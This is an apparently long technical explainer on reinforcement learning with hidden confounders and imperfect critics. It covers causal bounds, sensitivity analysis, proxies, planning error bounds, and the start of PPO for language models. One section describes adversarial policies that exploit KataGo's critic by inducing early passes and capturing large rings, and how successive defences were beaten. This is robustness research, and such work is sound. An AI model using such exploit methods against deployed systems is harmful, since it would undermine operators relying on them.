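A randomised trial answers that question directly, because random assignment makes severe cases equally common in both groups on average. In the hospital example, 200 patients in each group would almost always be enough to show that treatment helps, while a million of the original records would still make it look harmful. Real effects are usually smaller and take more patients to detect. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%.

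## Can the bias from hidden variables be bounded or removed?

A hospital cannot determine from its records alone whether its treatment helps. In the example from the previous section, half the patients received the treatment and 46% of them survived, compared with 74% of the others. The treatment raised survival by 20 percentage points, but the doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. A second hospital would have identical records if all its patients were equally ill, its doctors chose whom to treat at random, and the treatment lowered survival by 28 percentage points. A method that uses only the records must give both hospitals the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however many patients they add.

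An analyst can still narrow down the answer, and how far depends on what else they are willing to assume.

### Bounds without further assumptions

In the records, half of the patients were treated, and their survival rate was 0.46. Nobody knows how the other half would have fared with treatment, but their survival rate must lie between 0 and 1. If the hospital treated everyone, survival would therefore be between 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.23 and 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.73. If it treated no one, the same calculation gives 0.37 to 0.87.

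Both ranges contain the true values, 0.70 and 0.50, but they overlap, so they don't show which policy is better. More data would not help, because with two actions and an outcome between 0 and 1, the range for the difference always has a width of 1 and always includes zero. Here it runs from −0.64 to +0.36.

A cautious analyst who chose the action with the higher lower bound on survival would withhold treatment, which is the worse of the two actions. That bound guarantees a survival rate of only 0.37, and the doctors already achieve 0.60.

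### The causal Bellman equation

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to every step of a long task. Their causal Bellman equation gives a lower bound L on the value of the best policy:

L(s, a) = p [r̄ + γ E max L(s′, a′)] + (1 − p) [r_min + γ min max L(s″, a′)]

p is the share of records in state s that contain action a, and r̄ is the average reward that followed it. E averages over the next states recorded after a, and both maxima are over the next action a′. The first bracket is the ordinary target. The second covers the occasions when the demonstrator (whoever produced the data) took a different action. It uses the lowest possible reward, r_min, and the worst next state, s″. Substituting the highest reward and the best state gives an upper bound.

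Repeated backups converge to a single solution if the records include every action in every state. But the range of possible values can be wide on long tasks. In the earlier example, if patients must survive three crises, the range is 0.01 to 0.39 for always treating (true value 0.34) and 0.05 to 0.66 for never treating (true value 0.13).

The lower bound also favours common actions. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, an action that makes up 10% of the records cannot have a lower bound above 0.10, even if it always succeeded. An action that makes up 90% of the records and has an average outcome of 0.5 has a lower bound of 0.45. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound is therefore often close to copying the demonstrator's most common action.

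### Atari with part of the screen hidden

Causal-DQN trains a deep Q-network with this equation. For each record, it updates the estimates for all actions. The recorded action gets the ordinary target, and every other action gets a target equal to the lowest reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in a random sample. Averaged over many records, these targets have the weights p and 1 − p, so the network doesn't have to estimate p.

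Li and colleagues tested it on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator, a trained agent with a memory, saw the whole screen, but the learner saw it with some areas masked. In Pong, the mask covered the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the records than they were.

Each agent trained for 1 million steps, with five random seeds per game. On the scale below, 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score:

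| Agent | Source of its data | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | Its own play | 0.13 |
| Ordinary DQN | Demonstrator | 0.10 |
| DQN with a memory | Demonstrator | 0.09 |
| Causal-DQN | Demonstrator | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. In Pong it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the programmed opponent could not return it. In Gopher, where the mask hid the gopher's tunnel, it waited near the centre and moved only when the animal broke through the ground, scoring 7,327 to the demonstrator's 5,481.

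### What explains the gap

The masks favour the method because Li and colleagues looked for areas that influenced the demonstrator but that a human player could do without. In six of the games, their description of the mask mentions only the score and the remaining lives. A good policy that ignores the hidden area therefore probably exists in every game, and it may be close to what the demonstrator already does. In the hospital, by contrast, the doctors choose each action half the time, so copying the more common action does not help, and the lower bound depends on the misleading survival rates.

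When the researchers used a stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's mean score fell to 0.55 of the demonstrator's, though its raw scores rose in most games. In Boxing, it did worse than random play because the new demonstrator fought in the masked half of the ring. When they masked the other half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

Confounding may also not be the main reason ordinary DQN failed on the demonstrator's data. Agents that learn from someone else's records tend to overrate untried actions. Causal-DQN lowers the estimates for those actions, so it would help with either problem. In Breakout, the mask hid only the score and the lives, yet ordinary DQN scored 1.2 with the demonstrator's data, below the 1.7 of random play. Hiding the score can hardly explain a result that low. The study did not test a conservative method such as CQL, plain imitation of the demonstrator,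 or ordinary DQN on unmasked records, any of which would help separate the two explanations.

The DQN that learned from its own play had no confounded data, so confounding cannot explain its low score. Li and colleagues note that it does learn gradually, with scores usually starting to rise after 3 million steps. The test at 1 million steps therefore shows that Causal-DQN learns faster when a skilled demonstrator is available, not that ordinary DQN cannot learn these games.

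The theory doesn't fully cover the experiment either. The equation assumes that the hidden variable takes a new, independent value at every step, but an opponent's paddle stays near where it was in the last frame.

### Robots with missing sensors

In tasks such as walking, actions vary continuously and the probability of any exact action is zero, so p has no direct meaning. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces p with a probability density and searches only nearby states for the best one. With these approximations, the result is no longer a guaranteed bound.

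They therefore use it only as a hint. They estimate an upper bound φ on the value of each state from confounded records, then let a new agent learn by its own interaction with an altered reward:

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except at the start and the end. In an endless task, only −φ at the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. A wrong φ can therefore slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

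Juliani and colleagues tested this in 18 settings by removing sensor readings from simulated robots. The agents' best returns averaged 1.29 times those of SAC without the hint, and the median was 1.09. The average would be 1.14 without one setting, in which the one-legged Hopper couldn't sense how fast its body and joints were turning. The return there rose from 372 to 1,442. Hints from CQL's value estimates made learning worse, with an average ratio of 0.85.

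An agent with a memory had the highest average, 1.93, but a median of only 0.89. It did very well on some of the simpler robots, where past readings can reveal the missing ones, but often failed on the others. When Hopper could sense none of its joint angles, the hint made no difference, and every agent failed.

### Limiting the influence of the hidden variable

The ranges become narrower if the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the choice of action. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, set the limit with a parameter Γ, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden variable can raise or lower the odds of an action (the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it).

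In the hospital, the odds of treatment are 1 for patients overall, 0.9/0.1 = 9 for severe cases and 1/9 for mild ones. The true Γ is therefore 9. With Γ = 1 there is no confounding, and with no limit the ranges are the same as before:

| Assumed limit Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.31 to 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.83 |
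| 9 | 0.26 to 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.87 |

An analyst who assumes that severity at most doubles the odds gets ranges that do not overlap and wrongly concludes that treatment does harm. The ranges begin to overlap at a limit of about 2.1, but treatment's range does not reach the true value of 0.70 until the limit is 9. No limit leads to the correct conclusion that treatment helps. Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but not that the opposite is true.

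The right limit can't be calculated from the records, so someone has to judge it, for instance by asking the doctors what they look at. The vasopressin study's figure of 1.46 is not directly comparable, because it came from a related calculation with a different measure. Even limits on odds are not always comparable. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) compares the odds at two values of the hidden variable with each other instead of with the overall odds. On that scale, the hospital needs a limit of 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81.

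### When every decision is confounded

Small influences can add up to a large bias over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which actions have no effect. A hidden coin toss decides whether the outcome is 1 or 0 and slightly influences every action. When this influence is limited to 2 on their scale, the behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 0.59 if the coin shows 1 and 0.41 if it shows 0.

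Among runs that take action 1 ten times in a row, an outcome of 1 is then 2^5 = 32 times as common as an outcome of 0. Off-policy evaluation would estimate the value of always taking action 1 at 0.97, when the true value is 0.50. With twenty decisions, the ratio would be 1,024.

The researchers therefore studied cases where the hidden variable affects only one decision, at a known time. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives. An unrecorded illness may influence that decision, but they assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

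They tested their bounds in a sepsis simulator, where the true values are known. The confounding level was 5, meaning that doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of one group of patients and 31% of the other. The bounds correctly ranked the policy with early antibiotics above the one without them for any assumed limit on confounding up to 5.6, which covers the true level. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides the importance weights by the limit, could rank them only up to a limit of 1.75. Their method still relies on importance sampling after the first decision, however, and estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

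For endless tasks, Kallus and Zhou restrict the hidden variable in another way. It can be a fixed trait of each patient or a new random draw at each step, but past actions must not influence it. A patient's income might qualify, but the severity of an illness under treatment usually would not. Under this assumption, their range is as narrow as the data and the limit allow. Computing it exactly is practical only for small problems, so they developed an approximation and demonstrated it on a small navigation task.

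### Instruments

Some records contain enough extra information to recover the true effect of an action. This information can include an instrument, which is a recorded variable that changes which action people take, is unrelated to the hidden variable, and affects the outcome only through the action.

Suppose the hospital has two teams of doctors, and patients arrive without regard to which team is on duty. The first team treats 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, as before. The second also treats 90% of severe cases, but 50% of mild ones.

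| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Survival | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The second team treats a 0.20 larger share of its patients, and its survival rate is 0.04 higher. Dividing 0.04 by 0.20 gives the correct effect, 0.20, without using severity.

This result depends on the assumptions. If the second team also had better nurses, who raised survival by 0.02 on their own, the estimate would be 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies random errors by five, because the teams differ so little. The estimate comes only from patients whose treatment depends on the team, here the mild cases. It also holds for the other patients only because treatment helps both groups equally.

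### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden one. Suppose a nurse writes "looks unwell" in the notes of 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same note would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the note is often wrong.

Two proxies together can remove the bias. Let the second be a blood test that is also high in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Given a patient's severity, the note and the test are unrelated to each other, the treatment doesn't affect the note, and the test result doesn't affect treatment or survival. The records of treated patients then show:

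| Treated patients | Share with the note | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| High test | 0.784 | 0.416 |
| Normal test | 0.615 | 0.585 |

The analyst looks for two scores, one for patients with the note and one for patients without it, whose average matches survival in both rows. The only solution is 0.2 with the note and 1.2 without it. The scores can exceed 1 because they are not probabilities. The rule that assigns them is called a bridge function. Half of all patients have the note, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.70, which is the true survival rate if everyone were treated. The same steps for untreated patients give scores of 0 and 1, which average 0.50.

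The method needs proxies that vary enough with the hidden variable. If the test were unrelated to severity, both rows would be the same and the scores would have no unique solution. If severity had three levels, a note that is only present or absent might not be enough. Statisticians call this requirement completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of function families described earlier. The analyst can't verify the requirement directly because nobody recorded severity.

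Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus have extended proxy methods to off-policy evaluation in tasks with many steps. Li and colleagues note that these methods usually need further assumptions, such as the existence of bridge functions, and they use bounds to avoid those assumptions. In their survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce a proxy-based method that raised rewards by 65% in confounded test tasks they had built themselves.

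### Data from other populations

Liao and colleagues combine datasets from different populations to learn a policy for a third population. For example, one hospital may have a usable instrument but no proxies, while another has proxies but treats different patients. The analyst first draws a diagram of which variables influence which, and marks the parts that may differ between populations. If the diagram shows that a drug's effect at a given severity is the same everywhere, the analyst can estimate that effect from one hospital's data and the rest from another's.

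The method then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all estimates compatible with the data. Doing so protects against uncertainty from limited data but not against errors in the diagram. For tasks with a single decision and a simple linear model, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. For longer tasks, the method assumes that the next state is normally distributed around its predicted value.

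### Treatments that the records get wrong

The recorded action itself may be wrong, for example because a nurse charted a drug late or a doctor cancelled an order. Suppose a hospital treats half its patients at random and the treatment raises survival from 0.50 to 0.70. If 10% of treated patients are recorded as untreated and 10% of untreated patients are recorded as treated, the apparent effect shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. If both error rates are 30%, it shrinks to 0.08.

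*Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) uses what happened next as evidence of the true action when the recorded one may be wrong. If blood pressure rises sharply after an hour with no recorded drug, the patient may have received one. The paper's estimator, LURE, combines the recorded action, the reward and the next state to estimate how likely each action was. In simulations with 5% to 30% of recorded actions wrong, LURE's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91% to 98% of the time.

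LURE was also applied to 500 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients. The outcome was a discounted sum of organ-failure scores, where lower is better. LURE estimated 62.1 for always giving intravenous fluids and 68.6 for never giving them, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. A standard doubly robust method gave estimates of 66.3 and 67.2, with heavily overlapping intervals.

But Bian and colleagues assume that the true treatment depended only on the recorded state. If doctors also responded to something unrecorded, LURE's estimates could still be confounded, and the narrower intervals do not account for that possibility.

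### What randomised actions settle

Randomly assigning treatment can distinguish the two hospitals described at the start of this section. Survival among treated patients will then be 0.70 in the first hospital and 0.46 in the second. Among untreated patients, it will be 0.50 in the first and 0.74 in the second. Reanalyzing the original records cannot distinguish the hospitals, because those records are identical.

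Assigning the treatment at random makes it independent of every hidden variable, including ones that nobody has thought of, whereas using an instrument or a proxy requires an argument about a particular variable.

The hospital doesn't have to randomise every decision. Suppose it has 10,000 patients and tosses a coin for 1,000 of them. Analysing only those 1,000 would give an estimated effect of about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.06. But the hospital has to record which decisions were random so that it can analyse them separately. If it pools them with the other 9,000, the apparent effect is −0.23, hardly better than the original −0.28. Causal-DQN's training data also included some random actions, but the algorithm did not label them as random when it stored them.

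In a task with many steps, removing the bias requires randomising decisions at every stage where confounding might occur. A critic can then learn from the random decisions alone, one step at a time. This gives correct values if the recorded state contains everything from the past that affects the future. If unrecorded severity persists from one step to the next, bootstrapping can still give wrong values. Monte Carlo averages avoid that error, but few randomised runs will follow any given policy for long.

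## What does a planner do with an error in its value estimate?

The remedies so far are meant to make the critic's estimates more accurate. A planner can instead rely on them less, because it simulates the next steps with a model and uses the critic only for what comes afterwards. But it also compares many possible futures and picks the one with the highest score, which can lead it to the states whose values the critic overestimates most.

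### Three ways to combine a model with a critic

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari, searches a tree of simulated moves. It repeatedly follows a path down the tree until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. The critic scores that position, and MuZero averages the score into the value of every move on the path. Later paths favour moves with high averages, moves that a policy network rates as likely, and moves the search has rarely tried.

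TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots. It samples many short action sequences and simulates each one with a learned model. Each sequence of H steps gets the score

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate for the state at the end. TD-MPC2 then samples new sequences near the best ones, takes the first action of the result, and plans again at the next step.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two three-step plans. Plan A earns 1 at each step and ends in a state worth 5, so its score is 6.4. Plan B earns nothing and ends in a state worth 6, so its score should be 4.4. If the critic estimates B's final state at 11, B scores 8.0 and the planner chooses it.

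Dreamer plans before it has to act. It trains an actor and a critic on sequences generated by its model, and afterwards the actor picks actions directly. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. Errors in Dreamer's critic affect behaviour through the actor's training.

### How much lookahead helps

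Suppose the model is perfect and the critic's estimates are never off by more than e. The planner looks H steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again. The loss it can suffer follows in three steps:

1. The critic's error is discounted H times before it reaches a plan's score, so each score is off by at most γ^H e.
2. The planner may overrate the plan it chooses by that amount and underrate the best plan by the same amount. Its action can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2γ^H e.
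3. It can lose this much at every step. With later losses discounted, the total is at most 2γ^H e (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2eγ^H/(1 − γ).

According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this planner's H-step lookahead is equivalent to a one-step lookahead with a better critic, whose estimates come from solving the other H − 1 steps.

For e = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is:

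| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 198 |
| 50 | 121 |
| 200 | 27 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing until the planner looks 69 steps ahead.

The loss can come close to the limit. Suppose an agent in room A receives a penalty of 1.97 for each step it stays, and no penalty for moving to room B or staying there. Both rooms have a true value of 0, because the agent can leave A at once, but the critic estimates 1 for A and −1 for B. With one step of lookahead, staying in A scores −1.97 + 0.99 = −0.98 and leaving scores −0.99, so the agent stays forever and loses a discounted total of 197. With two steps of lookahead, leaving scores −0.98 and the best plan that starts by staying scores −2.94, so the agent leaves.

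Replanning at every step makes the worst case larger. The planner can repeatedly give up reward to approach a state that looks good from H steps away, then abandon it one step later for another. If it completed each H-step plan before making the next, it would lose 2γ^H e only once every H steps, and the limit would be 2eγ^H/(1 − γ^H). At H = 50 that is 3.1 instead of 121. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound with this smaller factor and adds terms for errors in the model and in the search for the best plan. However, an agent that completes each plan cannot respond to surprises during it.

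Without discounting, the loss grows with the number of decisions. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) shows that one-step lookahead using value estimates with errors of up to e can lose 2e at each decision, or 2Ne over N decisions. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers a task of T steps in which every value update looks h steps ahead and adds an error of at most e. An agent that also looks h steps ahead loses at most 2(T/h)e. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error of at most 0.01 per update, lengthening both lookaheads from 1 to 50 steps lowers this limit on the loss from 20 to 0.4.

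### Errors in the model

A learned model adds errors that grow with the length of the simulation, because each step starts from the previous step's prediction. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. After k steps the error is at most

ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

or kε if L = 1. With ε = 0.01, the limit after 50 steps is 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.50 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1.

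Longer lookahead reduces the effect of the critic's error but gives the model's errors more time to grow. Suppose the critic is off by up to 1, γ = 0.99, L = 1.1, and the model's one-step error is 0.00001. If errors in the predicted states cause equally large errors in the predicted rewards and in the final estimate, a plan's score can be off by 0.99 with one step of lookahead, 0.69 with 50 steps and 6.5 with 100 steps. In this example, lookahead helps up to about 50 steps and then quickly becomes harmful.

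*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a bound of this kind for models of networks, such as software tools that depend on one another. If γ times the growth factor is above 1, the part of the planner's possible loss due to these errors grows faster than linearly with H.

Like the bounds on critics, the growth factor describes a worst case, and it predicted actual errors poorly in tests on seven types of network. The factor was about 225 for fully connected networks, yet these had the lowest median error after 32 steps, and their simulations didn't diverge for any of three random seeds. For networks with a few highly connected hubs, the factor was only 24, but simulations diverged for all three seeds.

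### Long simulations in offline learning

Researchers who train agents on a fixed dataset usually penalise actions that aren't in it, to avoid overestimating their value, and simulate only a few steps, to limit model errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalty and simulates many more steps.

Neubay trains a group of models on the data, picks one, and simulates the current policy from a recorded state. The critic learns from an n-step target that combines the predicted rewards from the whole simulation with a value estimate of the final state. Simulations typically run for 64 to 512 steps. At γ = 0.99, the final estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. At 512 steps, overestimating the value of the final state has little effect on the target, provided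 that the predicted rewards are accurate.

To limit model errors, Ni and colleagues' method, Neubay, stops a simulation when its models' predictions differ too much, and it uses layer normalisation inside the models. Across 33 datasets, Neubay performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, with new best results on seven. Versions that simulated only a few steps failed because they severely overestimated values.

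Dropping the penalty helps most when the data are poor. In one test, an agent chooses between two slot machines, and the data cover only one, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the machine in the data. Without the penalty, an agent trained on models that disagree about the other machine tries it briefly and then keeps playing whichever pays more. This agent loses a little if the other machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

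The method depends on the models instead of the critic. Disagreement between models does not reveal errors they share, and the same is true of critics.

### Accurate steps and poor plans

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts the next step, which can be a poor measure of how useful it is for long plans. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, which learns from images to predict the effects of actions. In the task, an agent has to reach a goal position in a space with two rooms joined by one door.

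Singh compared three trained models whose one-step errors differed by up to sevenfold. When the goal was 25 frames away, the agent reached more goals with the more accurate models, 94% with Singh's best model and 84% with the one LeWorldModel's developers released. When the goal was 100 frames away and the agent had 150 steps, it reached only 26% and 14% with those two models, but 80% with the least accurate one. With the two more accurate models, the agent ended further from the goal than it did with random actions.

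The formula for model error shows how this could happen. A model with a one-step error of 0.001 and a growth factor of 1.2 can be off by 45 after 50 steps. A model with a larger one-step error of 0.007 but a growth factor of 1.05 can be off by at most 1.5 after the same number of steps.

Singh did not find the cause. Having to pass through the door did not consistently hurt the planner. With one model, the planner did 39 percentage points better when the start and the goal were in the same room, but with another it did 6 points worse in those cases. All the results come from one simple task and one random seed per model, and the distant goals came only from recordings in which the data-collecting agent had run out of time. The study therefore shows that one-step accuracy is not enough for long plans, but not that accuracy is harmful in general.

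### What the planner's own data leave out

The bias from picking the highest of several noisy estimates grows with the number of plans a planner compares. With a million equally good plans and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 4.9 too high on average. Tree search reduces this bias by averaging the estimates under each move.

An agent that visits an overrated state can learn the state's true value. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that TD-MPC2 often misses this correction because it uses two policies. The planner chooses the actions that produce the data, but the critic estimates the value of a separate policy network, which often prefers actions that the planner never takes. If the critic overrates those actions, the data contain nothing to correct the error.

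Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small map that has two end states. When the agent starts on the left, one-step lookahead always leads it to the end state with a reward of 10. It never visits the other end state, whose value the critic overestimates, so that estimate stays wrong. When the agent later starts on the right, this error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed the critic directly would have visited the overestimated state early on and corrected the estimate.

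They compared TD-MPC2's estimates with the average return of its policy network over 100 runs:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

According to Lin and colleagues, planning reduces dependence on the critic by at least a factor of γ^(H−1), which explains why TD-MPC2 can still do well on some tasks. For a three-step plan (H = 3) at γ = 0.99, however, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%, which is very little protection against errors in the critic.

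Their remedy adds a penalty that keeps the policy network close to the planner's recorded actions, much like the policy constraints used in offline learning. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it improved performance by large margins, especially on the humanoid tasks.

Planning during training also gives the critic useful data, because the planner tries many random action sequences and can reach good states that the policy network alone would miss. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's critic on runs of a simulated dog controlled by BMPC, a related method with a much stronger policy. The critic trained without the planner gave almost the same value to every run and greatly underestimated the returns. The critic trained with the planner also underestimated them, but by much less.

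These underestimates are compatible with the overestimates that Lin and colleagues measured. TD-MPC2's critic estimates the return of its own policy, and a stronger policy should get a higher return from the same states. Some of the gap in the dog test may therefore not be an error.

### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

In a game, an opponent can deliberately steer the program into states that its critic misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs suggested moves and an estimate of the chance of winning, and a tree search combines the two.

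Their first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, this opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new opponent against the restricted version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The new opponent lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses one move before the capture. The opponent is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

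More search helped KataGo, but not enough. A "visit" is one path through the search tree:

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each.

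Search helps so little partly because the same network scores the end of almost every simulated line of play. If that network misjudges the ring, most lines return the same wrong estimate, and only those that reach the capture reveal the loss. Suppose one in a hundred of the lines that start with some move reaches the capture and scores 0, while the rest score 0.99. The average is 0.98, so the move still looks excellent. KataGo's search also models its opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would, so it spends little time on replies that its own network rates poorly.

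A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other Go programs.

### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

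Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the way the usual networks process the board. New opponents beat all three:

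| Defended program | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the opponent that beat the December 2023 version won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. An opponent trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. But each defence worked mainly against the attacks in its training data, and small changes to the ring could defeat it. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

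Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would correct its critic's errors. TD-MPC2 has a similar problem, because its planner never visits some of the states that its critic overrates.

Defending against a known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues think that training on many more attacks might eventually work, but this would require ways to find them with less computation.

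### Noise that grows with distance

Even without an opponent, a critic's estimates may be too noisy to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent on a line that can step left or right. Every step gives a reward of −1, so a state's value is minus its distance to the goal. The critic's error is random, and its standard deviation is σ times that distance.

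At distance T, the two neighbouring states differ in value by 2, however far away the goal is. The noise in the comparison grows with T, and the chance of stepping the wrong way is

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a normal error with standard deviation 1 falls below x. With σ = 0.1, the agent steps the wrong way 8% of the time at distance 10 and 44% of the time at distance 100. If the errors are fixed, as they are in a trained network, the agent can also get stuck moving back and forth between two states.

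The formula assumes that errors in neighbouring states are independent. Real critics often make similar errors in neighbouring states, and these partly cancel when the planner compares those states, so the formula may overestimate the problem.

### Subgoals and their limits

Hierarchy reduces this noise by having a high-level policy pick a subgoal k steps away and a low-level policy choose actions to reach it. Subgoals k steps to the left and right differ in value by 2k instead of 2, so they are easier to compare. The chance of picking the wrong subgoal follows the same formula, with T/k in place of T.

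For a goal 100 steps away and a subgoal 10 steps away (k = 10), each of the two levels errs 8% of the time. The agent steps the wrong way when exactly one level errs, which happens about 15% of the time, compared with 44% without subgoals.

However, when the goal is 1,000 steps away and k = 10, the high level picks the wrong subgoal 44% of the time, and the agent steps the wrong way 45% of the time. Larger values of k make the low level's task harder, and even the best value, about 32, lowers the agent's error rate only to 44%. A third level, with subgoals 100 and 10 steps away, would lower it to 20% if all the errors were independent. But each extra level has to be trained and can introduce errors of its own.

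Zhang and colleagues instead choose subgoals without the critic. They train a generative model on recorded data to propose states k steps ahead, and steer its proposals towards the goal at decision time. In a large maze, an existing critic-based method often proposed subgoals that led to dead ends or ran into walls, while the generated subgoals followed the corridors more reliably. The new method also did better than earlier ones on a range of navigation and object-handling tasks, with its largest gains in mazes.

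In the line example, generated subgoals are better exactly when the generator picks the wrong direction less often than the critic would. Zhang and colleagues note that the generator can also get worse as the goal moves further away or the data become sparser.

Generated subgoals may also be impossible to reach. Zhao found that most planning agents that generate their own subgoals don't check whether they are reachable, and act erratically when pursuing impossible ones. A learned evaluator can estimate whether the agent can reach a subgoal and reject those it judges unreachable. Adding one significantly improved several kinds of planning agents, but the evaluator can be wrong about subgoals unlike those in its training data.

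## Are the critics used to train language models reliable on long tasks?

A planner uses its critic while it acts, but a language model usually writes without one. Developers instead use the critic during training to work out which parts of an answer made success more or less likely. The horizon can be very long, because a model may write ten thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) on one mathematics problem and usually gets its only reward after the last one.

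### What PPO does with a critic

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the model in rounds:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a checker or a reward model scores them.
2. The critic estimates the expected final score at every token.
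3. PPO combines the scores and the estimates into an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected.
4. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. A limit removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, often 20%.
5. The critic learns from the same answers, and the next round starts with new ones.

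Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the usual method for the third step. It adds up the temporal-difference errors from a token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models,

A = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

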